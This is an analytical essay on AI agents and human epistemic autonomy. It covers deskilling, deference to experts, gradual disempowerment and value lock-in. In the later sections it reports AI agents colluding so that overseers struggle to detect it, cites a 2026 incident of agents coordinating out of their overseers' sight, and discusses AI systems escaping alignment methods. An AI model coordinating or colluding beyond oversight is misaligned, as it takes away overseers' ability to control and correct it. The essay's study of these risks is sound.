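In Google DeepMind's account of epistemic AI agents, Marchal and colleagues consider deskilling together with the effects of agents on one another. They warn of collective cognitive atrophy, in which a whole population loses the ability to reason without AI. A person who loses a skill can ask someone who still has it, but if the whole population lost it, no one would be left to ask. They also warn of epistemic drift, in which agents that are poorly matched to human standards of evidence gradually change what people treat as knowledge.

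The proposed remedies apply to both the agents and the institutions around them. Agents should be competent, make claims that others can test and refute, and behave as a careful inquirer would. Technical records should let people trace a claim to its source, but these records help only people who have the time and skill to use them.

"Knowledge sanctuaries", a proposed response to the loss of skill, would protect people's resilience by preserving settings for human knowledge and reasoning. A school district might apply the idea by having its staff do one evaluation a year without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. The idea of regular unaided practice is consistent with the experiments on learning, in which people did worse after working with an assistant that supplied answers.

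However, nobody has shown how much practice would be enough, and unaided work may be slower and contain more errors. Districts short of money might be the first to drop unaided work. A sanctuary for it would also have to include people who make real decisions, since a skill that only a few specialists keep would not help a board member question a report.

### Tutors, critics and forming a view first

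AI can give hints instead of answers, and in Bastani and colleagues' study the hints protected students from the harm that the ordinary chatbot did. In a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. The researchers tested them soon afterwards, so the trial does not show how long the knowledge lasted. Still, it is evidence that AI does not always weaken thinking.

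AI can also criticise work that people have done themselves. Thakkar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20,000 reviews for a machine-learning conference. An AI system privately told randomly selected reviewers where their comments were vague or mistaken, and 27 percent of those who received feedback revised their reviews. Researchers who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews to be better. The reviewers had read the paper and formed an opinion before the AI commented, which is the reverse of asking AI for a draft and then editing it.

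That order suggests that an agent should ask for the expert's view before giving its own, as Herdağdelen and colleagues also propose. Their data suggest that this helps less than one might hope. Analysts who had already stated a view still switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed. Overall, the agent's leaning changed these analysts' choices by 53 percentage points, compared with 72 points across all the analytical decisions. Even this difference may not come from stating a view first, because the analysts who did so chose to and may have held firmer opinions.

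*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the rule more directly. Some participants had to make a decision before they saw an AI recommendation, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations compared with showing an explanation alongside the advice, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, which gives a company that competes for users a reason not to adopt them. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most, so those most likely to defer to the AI gain the least.

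Writing down a first view is also useful even when people later abandon it, because it shows how far the agent changed their view, which their later accounts may not. If twenty research officers in different districts recorded their choice of measure before consulting the same agent, a reader could tell whether they had agreed independently or only after the agent's advice. This takes a few minutes, though people who expect the agent to settle the matter may write down whatever comes to mind.

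Herdağdelen and colleagues also propose presenting the strongest case for both options, which deals more directly with what went wrong in their experiment, where analysts heard only one side. Turner similarly suggests telling an agent to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to know how the alternatives would change the conclusion, which takes much less work to find out with agents. The cooperative's four decisions allow 2⁴, or 16, different analyses. An agent could run them all and report how many show a gain above the board's threshold.

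If 15 of the 16 do, it hardly matters which options the agent favours. If only eight do, the board can see that the answer depends on what it wants to measure, and decide that for itself. But the agent would still have listed the four decisions, and the analyst would need enough skill to notice if it had missed one.

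## When dependence on AI systems is a loss of epistemic autonomy

The analysts who worked with a coding agent adopted most of its choices, and many called the result their own. Depending on AI agents in this way might not be a harmful loss of independent thought, since people take most of what they know from others and are better off for it. Few of those analysts could have derived the statistical methods they used, for example, and nobody thinks they should have proved a method themselves before using it.

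### Why relying on experts can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the best-known defence of relying on experts. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor, without having his own evidence for either. He argues that such beliefs can be rational. If A has evidence for a claim, and B has good reasons to believe that A does, then B has good reasons to believe the claim. This holds even if B could not carry out A's research, judge its quality or understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each person could check a smaller part of what was known.

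Hardwig calls the ideal of always thinking for oneself "romantic". Someone who pursued it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask other doctors, but then she is relying on more experts. If she thinks of an objection herself, only someone with medical training can tell whether it is a good one. Hardwig concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone she accepts as an expert, unless she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. If the experts disagree, she should suspend judgment where she can.

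Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He argues that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it although no single member does.

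### Whether to set one's own reasons aside

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that deferring to an authority can be an exercise of autonomy. She reasons that people cannot avoid trusting their own faculties, and that consistency then commits them to trusting others. In her view, a person should accept another's belief if they conscientiously judge that doing so will serve them better than working the matter out alone. The resulting belief must be one that would survive their own careful reflection. She also argues that the authority's belief should replace the person's other reasons on the question instead of being weighed with them, which philosophers call pre-emption.

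A calculation supports pre-emption. Suppose an expert answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the school board member answers 60 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The expert is right and the board member wrong on 36 percent of questions (0.9 × 0.4), and the reverse happens on 6 percent (0.1 × 0.6). So when they disagree, the expert is right six times out of seven. Unless the board member can tell when she is the one who is right, she does best by deferring every time.

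Sometimes she can tell. She may know something the expert does not, such as that two of the district's schools never enforced their phone ban. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?*, argues that a person who has reasons for a belief but does not use them loses her justification for it. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) points out that if a person and an authority already hold the same belief for the same reasons, pre-emption requires her to drop those reasons and believe it only because the authority does.

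When someone consults a panel of AI agents, their conclusion can depend on whether they weigh the panel's verdict against their own reasons or let it pre-empt them. The board member who weighed a unanimous yes from five correlated agents against her doubts about phone bans ended slightly below even odds. Under pre-emption, she would have dropped her doubts and put the odds at 2.7 to 1 in favour. Pre-emption works well with a real authority, but if the panel is weaker than it looks, dropping her doubts removes the only thing that might have held her back.

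### Three accounts of autonomy

Whether deference reduces a person's autonomy depends on what autonomy is. The simplest account equates it with self-reliance. *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who in 2006 described a supposed ideal of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out for herself. By this standard any deference reduces autonomy, though the loss may be worth accepting. Nobody could meet the standard, since even knowing her own date of birth requires a person to take someone else's word. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* agrees with Hardwig that such a life would be defective, but concludes that philosophers should stop calling it autonomous.

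On a second account, autonomy means responding to reasons, including reasons to trust or distrust a source. A patient can defer to her doctor as much as she likes and remain autonomous, as long as she would notice if the treatments kept failing and look for another doctor. Zagzebski's view is close to this one, because it holds that people must judge for themselves whom to believe.

The third account requires understanding. A person who gets a true belief from a trustworthy source should also grasp why it is true, well enough to explain it and apply it to a new case. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) draws on Michael Lynch's similar complaint that search engines make people passive knowers, who collect information easily but do not learn how it fits together. In Hardwig's example of belief without understanding, an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle.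 He has every reason to believe it but no idea what it means.

### One correct verdict

Suppose five agents correctly tell the board member that phone bans help a little in districts like hers, and she accepts their conclusion. She has a page from each agent but cannot see which models they run on or how they reached that conclusion.

If autonomy is self-reliance, she has given up some of it, but no more than if five professors had told her the same thing. This definition therefore gives no reason to worry more about AI than about professors.

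If autonomy is responsiveness to reasons, whether she has lost it depends on what she would have done in other circumstances. She may have tested the agents on older questions that trials had settled, and been ready to stop relying on them if they failed or if she learned that a maker of phone pouches had paid for them. In that case she has lost no autonomy, even though she cannot inspect the agents' reasoning, just as a patient cannot inspect her doctor's. But if she would have accepted anything five agents agreed on, she has lost autonomy even though the verdict is true.

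In a harder case between these two, the board member may be alert to any disagreement among her agents, but they share the same mistakes and so never disagree when they are wrong. It seems better to say that she has lost some autonomy through no fault of her own than that she keeps it because she is as careful as anyone could be. The point of responding to reasons is to be able to correct one's beliefs, and she can't. If so, the people who build and run AI systems can reduce someone's autonomy without changing anything about her.

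If autonomy requires understanding, she falls short, however careful she was. She could not tell a parent why phone bans help, or whether one would help at a school where pupils already leave their phones at the door. More accurate agents would not change this, but a good explanation would if she understood it.

Hardwig's objection also applies to this account, because nobody has time to understand everything she acts on. But we can reasonably expect more understanding from people in some roles than in others. The board member can take aspirin without knowing how it works, but when she votes on rules for other people's children, she owes them reasons. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, writes that public decision-makers must depend on experts and that deferring to them is presumptively rational, but that it tends to close the debate. He doesn't think the answer is for everyone to master every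 complex field. A school board could require less, for example that at least two members be able to explain the case for a policy and answer questions about it before the board votes.

### What changes when the experts are AI systems

Hardwig's defence relies on how expert communities work, and AI collectives may work differently. He argues that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. When agents cite one another, the chain may end in an unsupported assertion, like the one Boots's agents treated as verified, or run in a circle through web pages that earlier agents wrote. Scholars also sometimes copy citations to works they have not read, but a reader can usually trace a claim to a person and ask where it came from.

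Hardwig's advice to suspend judgment when experts disagree also works only if the disagreement is visible. Researchers disagree about phone bans, and the board member would probably find this out if she asked three of them. But three agents with similar training may all give her the same cautious yes. She would then think the question was settled and, following Hardwig's rule, defer.

Hardwig worries less about bias among experts than between experts and laypeople, because a biased expert's peers can test his arguments and will find him out. AI agents may be worse at detecting bias in their peers, since AI judges tend to favour models that share their mistakes. Human experts can share mistakes too, as when a generation of doctors learns the same error from the same textbook. The difference is one of degree, but it is easier to get around a shared error by consulting a doctor from another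 country than by finding a model with different training data.

It is also harder to trace how an AI system reached a conclusion. Most of the 99 physicists could not explain every number in their paper, but for each number there was presumably someone who could. Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, a draft paper, sets out what a chatbot user, or an expert she trusts, would have to know to justify a belief by looking at the system's reasoning:

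- how the system generated the answer
- what its reasons rested on, including the quality of the data
- that nobody had tampered with it
- how to find the source of a mistake

Even experts with full access may be unable to establish the first two. Schneider wrote about models from 2024, and agents can now record their searches and calculations, which helps with the second and fourth. But these records may not show why an agent used one method rather than another.

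Schneider also argues that, however good a model is, updating it makes it a different system, so evidence that the old version was reliable may not apply to the new one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep her autonomy by testing her sources. The board member who checked her agents in spring may be consulting different ones by autumn, under the same names. Schneider adds that as AI services become connected, even specialists may struggle to tell where the network a person relies on begins and ends.

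### Authority without responsibility

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. *Epistemic Authority* describes one kind of authority that even thermometers and GPS systems have, and an accurate AI system would presumably have it too. Some scholars have argued that people are obliged to rely on AI systems that predict very accurately. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects this view and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are.

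Hauswald (2025) examined the arguments for and against treating large language models as artificial epistemic authorities. One difficulty is that philosophers usually define testimony as something a speaker intends to communicate, and current AI systems probably have no such intentions. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* places Hauswald among the philosophers who respond by revising existing concepts to suit AI or inventing new ones. According to the thesis, this probably does little to settle the important questions. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that these systems cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility or answer for what they produce.

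Responsibility matters because it gives laypeople a reason to trust what they can't check. The board member can't follow an engineer's calculations for a new gym roof, but she knows that he could lose his licence for getting them wrong. An AI agent has no licence to lose, although the company that runs it may have a reputation to protect. People trust thermometers, which can't be held responsible either, but thermometers fail in simple ways that their owners can notice. Mizrahi's condition therefore seems too strict for simple instruments, but more reasonable for systems whose mistakes a layperson would miss.

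If the agents are not responsible, the people who use them may be. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand work to AI through enhancements such as neural implants remain as responsible as before for mistakes in the final product, and that the designers may sometimes share the responsibility. If the same is true of an ordinary panel of agents, the board member must answer for a judgment she could not check. The designers' share is harder to assign in a collective, because an error may have passed through agents from several companies, each of which can blame the others.

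### Changing one's mind and opting out

Coeckelbergh is more concerned with whether people can give up a belief than with whom they believe. He defines epistemic agency as control over how one forms and revises beliefs. His example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and later learns that science does not support the belief that white people are superior. She wants to give up this belief and is free to do so, but he thinks AI could make it harder in three ways. Political manipulators can use AI to target her with propaganda. Personalised feeds can leave out opposing voices or lead her to distrust them. AI can also show her statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success, without the causal knowledge that would stop her from misreading them.

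Coeckelbergh compares this to a nudge, which leaves every option open but makes one of them easier. It is easier for Claire to keep her old belief than to revise it. He does not expect people to question everything all the time, but he is concerned about the obstacles they meet when they want to change their minds. His argument is conceptual, so it can't show how large those obstacles are, and most of it concerns social media. But the board member faces a similar imbalance. She can accept a unanimous report in a minute, but to question it she has to find and read the studies herself.

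Hardwig says that he can choose where to establish his own intellectual autonomy. This makes dependence on experts easier to accept, because a person who trusts them about cars and medicine can still work through the question she cares about most. But she can do that only if she still has alternatives to AI. If the district has cut its research officer's post and a web search returns mainly AI summaries, the board member is free to opt out but would find it very hard to. Even if she stopped consulting agents, she would still read their work in newspapers and in letters from parents.

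### Audits and access

AI systems may in some respects give people better grounds for trust than human experts do. An auditor can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing one detail, such as who is paying for the answer, without the model's memory of earlier attempts affecting the result. Nobody can test a human expert this way, so if a professor of education takes money from a phone company, a school board member who relies on his advice can only guess whether he would have reached the same conclusion without it.

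However, an audit needs access to the model, which the company that owns it can refuse. The audit's results may no longer hold after the next update. It can also miss what happens when agents interact, because groups of agents sometimes settle on an answer that one could not predict from the first choices each made separately. And the board member has to trust the auditor, so in Hardwig's terms the audit only lengthens the chain of authority. If autonomy means responding to reasons, that is acceptable as long as the auditor has real evidence and the board member would hear about a bad result. She still would not learn from the audit why phone bans work.

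AI can also free people from dependence on local authorities. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that the internet may expand people's epistemic agency by making information more widely available, and the same could be true of AI. If Claire's family, school and friends all share her belief, an AI system may be the first source to show her the evidence against it. A board member's only adviser may be a superintendent who has staked his reputation on the phone ban. Five agents with overlapping errors may be a great improvement on that superintendent, even if they compare poorly with a well-run scientific community. The board member can also ask him questions that she would not have thought of before.

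Coeckelbergh also notes that well-educated people have more power than others to shape their own beliefs. Cheap AI advice could narrow that gap, or widen it if only educated people know how to question the advice. The benefit also depends on the agents adding to local sources. If the superintendent, the local newspaper and the board all consult the same agents, the board member again has only one authority, and she can't ask this one in person what it meant.

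### Which influences count as losses

The three accounts agree about some of the ways in which AI collectives influence people and disagree about others.

| What happens | Self-reliance | Responding to reasons | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person counts fake accounts as independent supporters | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| She gives way because disagreeing with a group of agents is uncomfortable | Loss | Loss | Loss |
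| She loses the skills she needs to notice an agent's mistakes | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| She adopts an agent's choice of method without realising it | Loss | Loss | Partial loss |
| She accepts the verdict of a panel she has tested, without following its reasons | Loss | No loss | Loss |
| She learns an argument from an agent, checks it and understands it | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| Her own letter goes unread among thousands of AI-written ones | No loss | No loss | No loss |

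Under every theory of epistemic autonomy, people lose autonomy when fake accounts mislead them about their reasons for trust and hide the signs that would correct them. Even if the majority's view is true, counting its supporters does not explain why. People also lose autonomy under every theory when they yield to agents out of discomfort, even if the agents are right.

The analysts who adopted an agent's methods are a less clear case. They understood the arguments for their choices but rarely those for the alternative, and they could hardly correct for a leaning they had not noticed.

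The disagreement about the tested panel matters most in practice, because careful users of AI will often rely on one. For most of a person's beliefs, responding to reasons seems a sufficient standard, since by the other two her trust in a good doctor would also count as a loss of autonomy. When she has to justify a decision to the people it affects, understanding is the better standard.

None of the accounts fully covers homogenisation or crowding out. If a thousand parents each check and understand the same three points from an assistant, individual parents have lost autonomy only under the self-reliance account, even though the group's views have become less varied. Parents whose letters are crowded out and go unread have thought for themselves by any standard, but they have lost their influence on the decision.

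## Whether weakened judgment could lead to loss of human control or lasting error

When a thousand parents send a school board the same three points, the board misses whatever their AI assistant left out. If this also happened in parliaments, newsrooms and AI companies, whole societies might fail to notice their mistakes, including mistakes about how to control AI. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

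1. People and institutions come to form important judgments through AI collectives.
2. Those judgments become less independent, or less people's own.
3. Overseeing AI and correcting social mistakes require people who can disagree with the systems.
4. Competition makes it costly to opt out.
5. Errors or values can therefore persist, in the worst case indefinitely.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could weaken a society's ability to form accurate beliefs through persuasion, people handing over their thinking to AI, and feedback loops between people and AI. It ends by warning that humanity's ability to deal with any serious risk, from AI or anything else, may depend on how resilient its institutions are. Other researchers have focused on competition, the behaviour of large groups of AI systems, or how long a society's values could last.

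The conclusion can be unlikely even if every premise is plausible. If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about a third.

### How far people rely on AI collectives

Marchal and colleagues report a surge in the use of language models to find and interpret information. They expect agents to take on the work of scientists, journalists, forecasters and archivists if people keep delegating to them. This is good evidence that people rely on AI, but weaker evidence that they rely on groups of AI systems. Reliance on groups is still partly a forecast, since someone who asks a chatbot a question consults one system, though its answer may draw on pages that other systems wrote.

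In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) forecasts that very capable AI systems will join with leading apps and search engines to form one or more "global brains", worldwide networks whose behaviour nobody designed. People become "nodes" in such a network when they both send it information and respond to what it sends back, as social media users already do. Schneider finds it hard to tell whether a global brain exists yet, because it could have hidden capacities, but she thinks one is likely within five to ten years if current trends continue.

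We can infer little about a person's judgment from their being a node in a feedback loop, since someone who reads a newspaper and writes to the editor is in one too. The economist Glen Weyl goes further and says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, as a collective system that includes people and the natural world, according to Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). If he is right, people have long belonged to a larger intelligence, and what matters is whether they can still change its course.

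Schneider's "megasystem control problem" is more useful here. This is the possibility that AI services from different companies organise themselves into a larger system that escapes the usual methods for making AI behave as people want. If the school board member consults five agents from five companies, each company can test its own agent, but none is responsible for testing all five together. Schneider leaves open whether the result would be bad. A global brain might warn people of natural disasters and disease outbreaks, although the same sensors could serve a surveillance state.

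### The case that AI improves society's reasoning

People adopt agents' choices without noticing, and in simulations, feedback between people and AI can narrow the range of ideas. But a person who relies on AI for one task may still reason better overall. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI could be an "unprecedented lever" for improving how people form beliefs, though they don't expect this to happen by default.

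In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) combined predictions from 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. Two of the models became more accurate when given the human crowd's median prediction, but a simple average of the human and machine predictions was more accurate still. If people had copied the models' predictions, they would have added nothing to that average, so the benefit depends on people continuing to make their own forecasts.

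AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that responded to their particular reasons. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. All three researchers also co-wrote *AI Epistemic Risks*. The two papers are compatible, since a system that can argue people out of a false belief may also be able to argue them into one.

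DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that a language model correctly identified most false headlines, but showing people its fact-checks did not make them better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that mediates group deliberation, left groups less divided, but researchers have not yet shown that the members reasoned better.

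History gives some reason to doubt alarming forecasts. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, recalls a 1941 study that described more than half of the children it covered as severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about AI-made misinformation are also overblown, because a larger supply of false stories doesn't make people want to read more of them. Most known covert AI campaigns have had small audiences, which is consistent with this argument.

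Past false alarms are a reason to demand good evidence for the next one, but they can't show that it is false. The printing press did help transform European religion and politics. AI systems also differ from radio and television, which carried what people had written, in that AI systems can write, select and judge material themselves.

Rival developers may preserve some variety among AI models. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that early choices about training data and rules leave lasting differences between models. Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, for example, and Elon Musk has promoted his company's Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot. Such differences make it less likely that the whole world will adopt one set of opinions. But models with different politics can still share factual mistakes, and a person who asks only one of them gains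 little from the others.

### Why correcting mistakes requires dissent

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that societies need people who disagree. People are often wrong, he wrote, but they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. They need discussion because they have to argue about what their experience means. For example, if pupils' marks fall after a phone ban, the ban may have failed or the exam may have been unusually hard, and a school board considers both explanations only if someone raises them.

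Mill wrote that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the common view leaves out. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it end up holding the correct view as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. A board that simply votes as its AI agents recommend would still have that problem if the agents became more accurate.

Mill worried mainly about censorship and social pressure, but AI collectives might make dissent rarer without silencing anyone, if agents settled most questions before people had a reason to argue. AI could also supply dissent. Mill recommended inventing the strongest opposing arguments where no real opponents exist, and he cited the devil's advocate the Catholic Church heard before declaring anyone a saint. But he also wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them. A parent who sincerely opposes the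 ban will keep looking for evidence after the meeting, while an AI critic usually stops when the task ends.

A few dissenters can be enough for a society to catch a shared mistake. Suppose 50 school districts accept the same false claim, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of containing someone who notices the mistake. The chance that anyone notices is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. If reliance on AI cuts each district's chance to 1 percent, the chance that anyone notices falls to 39 percent. Most people can therefore defer to AI without much danger, as long as enough others keep checking and the rest listen to them.

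Even if people still disagree, institutions may stop taking their views into account. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that AI could make institutions' decisions more opaque, concentrate authority in the companies that provide the models, and make institutions worse at processing what the public tells them. A parent who spots the mistake about phone bans can't correct it if an AI summary of public comments leaves out her letter.

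Overseeing AI is harder than questioning a school policy, because the overseer must sometimes conclude that a system is wrong even when several other systems agree with it. AI systems can help with the checking, but they may make the same mistakes, and people who have lost the relevant skills can't tell when that happens. Even if it is rational for most people to defer to a well-tested panel of AI systems, some people must still be able to test it.

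*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion is especially hard for overseers to detect because each agent may look harmless when examined alone. One of the report's case studies concerns algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market. Inspecting the software at a single petrol station might reveal only a program that reacts to a rival's prices. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, also describes the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents. That incident shows that agents can coordinate out of their overseers' sight, but it is not evidence about how people think.

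### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Firms need workers, whose spending then influences what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did this work, people could still vote and shop, but firms and governments would have less reason to care what they wanted. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

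One account of culture treats ideas, habits and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Some variants, such as recipes, help the people who adopt them, while others exploit people's weaknesses. But all of them have depended on people to spread them, so a belief that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when the community failed. AI systems could create and spread ideas without depending on people, and might favour ideas that are easy for AI to process. They could also produce new kinds of propaganda faster than people learn to recognise them.

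A pattern of behaviour can evidently pass from AI into human culture and back into AI. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Even a model from another company, Meta's Llama 3.1, could behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. But people noticed this particular pattern, and companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent it.

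Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists can now make more elaborate work and distribute it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Similarly, people might use AI to write more and better books but have little effect on which ideas spread.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can each be used to corrupt the others, as well as to keep them in check. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money to influence both government policy and attitudes to smoking.

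Trying to fix one system can create problems in another. If AI took most jobs and the state paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. If the state protected people from harmful AI content, it would gain power over what they read. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would not fully solve these problems, because AI-made culture might already have changed what they wanted.

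Much of this argument holds even if everyone reasons well. A nation of clear thinkers could still lose influence if nobody needed their work. Weaker judgment would add to the danger by making this loss harder to notice and resist.

### How costly it is to opt out

Bariach and Law illustrate competitive pressure with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. More captains may ignore the next warning. Their example is about AI agents, but firms and governments that slow down to let people decide could face the same pressure from rivals that don't.

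How quickly a cautious firm loses market share depends on how much its caution slows its growth. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One keeps people in charge of its main decisions and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 5 percent. After 50 years, the cautious firm still has 28 percent of their combined business, and governments have had all that time to change the rules. If the other firm grew by 23 percent a year instead, the cautious firm's share would fall below 1 percent in 26 years.

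A school board is under much less pressure. It can spend an extra month reading studies without losing its pupils, though a tight budget may push it toward cheap AI advice. Courts and universities could also keep slower methods if voters and funders allowed it. The premise is therefore more convincing for trading firms and armies than for the public bodies where people argue about what is true or fair.

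Governments can reduce the pressure by requiring everyone to use human judgment. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require developers to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output. But this power is of little use to someone who can't tell when the system is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the required oversight. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it may still satisfy the rule.

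An agency could test its officials by planting known mistakes among the recommendations and counting how many they catch. This would take time and annoy the officials, but it would show whether they were exercising any judgment. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory oversight, among other measures, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Firms have more incentive to evade the rules when keeping people involved loses them more profit, and a country that adopts the rules alone may fall behind others.

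### Would people resist?

Jedlička mainly criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for leaving out society's response. He argues that they describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People who saw their jobs or freedoms disappearing would organise, as the Luddites did when they broke power looms in England in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did in 2023 when they went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

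He also doubts that AI will have the same effects everywhere. Europe has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party controls the economy more tightly. Some societies might therefore lose much more human influence than others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment that is "global and permanent".

Kulveit and colleagues already answer some of these points. They consider whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and reply that firms could use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that resistance depends on. A state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might put down unrest before it spread. They also fear that the countries whose people gave up the most control could end up with the strongest economies. Jedlička finds their treatment of revolt too brief. He also calls such scenarios technologically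 deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as the main driver of social change. This criticism is only partly fair, because the paper puts so much weight on the incentives of firms and states.

Timing probably matters more than either side acknowledges. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because studios still needed them. If people wait until firms and armies no longer need them, a strike or a mutiny will achieve much less.

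Jedlička's history is better evidence that people resist than that their resistance succeeds, and he concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects. His alternative is also worrying, since he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". Still, his criticism points to a gap in the argument by Kulveit and colleagues. They explain how pressures against human influence could reinforce one another, but they do not show that those pressures would outweigh resistance everywhere. Schneider compares people who gradually come to depend on chatbots to a frog in slowly heating water, but she acknowledges that a real frog apparently jumps out.

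### How long an error could last

Some errors persist even though people recognise them. In Jedlička's example, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between British railway companies over how far apart to lay the rails. Once companies had built their track and trains to a standard, changing it would have been expensive regardless of what anyone thought of it. Similarly, a school district that had dismissed its research staff might keep using AI agents it knew were unreliable.

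In a simple model where a society has the same chance p of correcting a mistake in each decade, the chance that the mistake survives for n decades is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above zero, this chance approaches zero as n grows, so a mistake can last a long time without being permanent.

| Chance of correction per decade | Mistake survives 100 years | Mistake survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Almost never |
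| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 82% |

If the chance of correcting a mistake fell from 20 percent to 2 percent per decade, that would be terrible for the people living with it, but the mistake would still probably end within a thousand years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the chance of correction would have to be about seven in a million per decade.

The real chance of correction could rise as the damage became obvious, or fall as evidence disappeared. Marchal and colleagues point out that AI archivists could influence which knowledge remains accessible to future generations. But people can relearn lost skills, and new generations question what their parents believed. Similar opinions and weak skills seem very unlikely to keep the chance of correction that low for so long unless something also actively prevents change.

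Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI with human-level abilities across most tasks would make extreme lock-in technically possible, with an institution pursuing the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Past regimes changed because leaders died, successors had other ideas and rivals took power. Software doesn't age and can be copied exactly, so an institution run by AI systems could store a precise record of its founders' values and check every new copy of those systems against it.

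For an error to become permanent, the society that holds it would also have to be safe from rivals. Riedel's *What is lock-in?* defines lock-in as a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which is an AI whose values never change. Several competing powers would not meet this definition, even if each had a very uniform culture. Variety between countries therefore matters more for avoiding permanent error than for helping any one citizen think independently.

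The philosopher William MacAskill worries in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that one set of values could become permanent before people discover what is wrong with it. If the values of 1700 had become permanent, slavery would have continued. He therefore wants a world in which societies can try different ways of living and learn from one another. This extends Mill's case for dissenting opinions to whole societies. The drawback is that leaving room for moral improvement also leaves room for harmful ideas.

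The evidence for permanent lock-in is thin. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" series relied partly on the idea, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called it a weak point of his argument and his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues later worked out the case in much more detail, but they argue that lock-in would be feasible, which does not show that it is likely.

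### Recoverable harm and existential risk

The claim that errors could persist indefinitely is the weakest of the five premises. Even if the other four are all true, they show only that societies would make more shared mistakes and correct them more slowly. Permanent error also requires an institution that can defeat every rival and keep its values fixed. Weakened judgment could help create such an institution, for example if voters handed power to AI systems without understanding what they were giving up, but it could not keep the institution in place.

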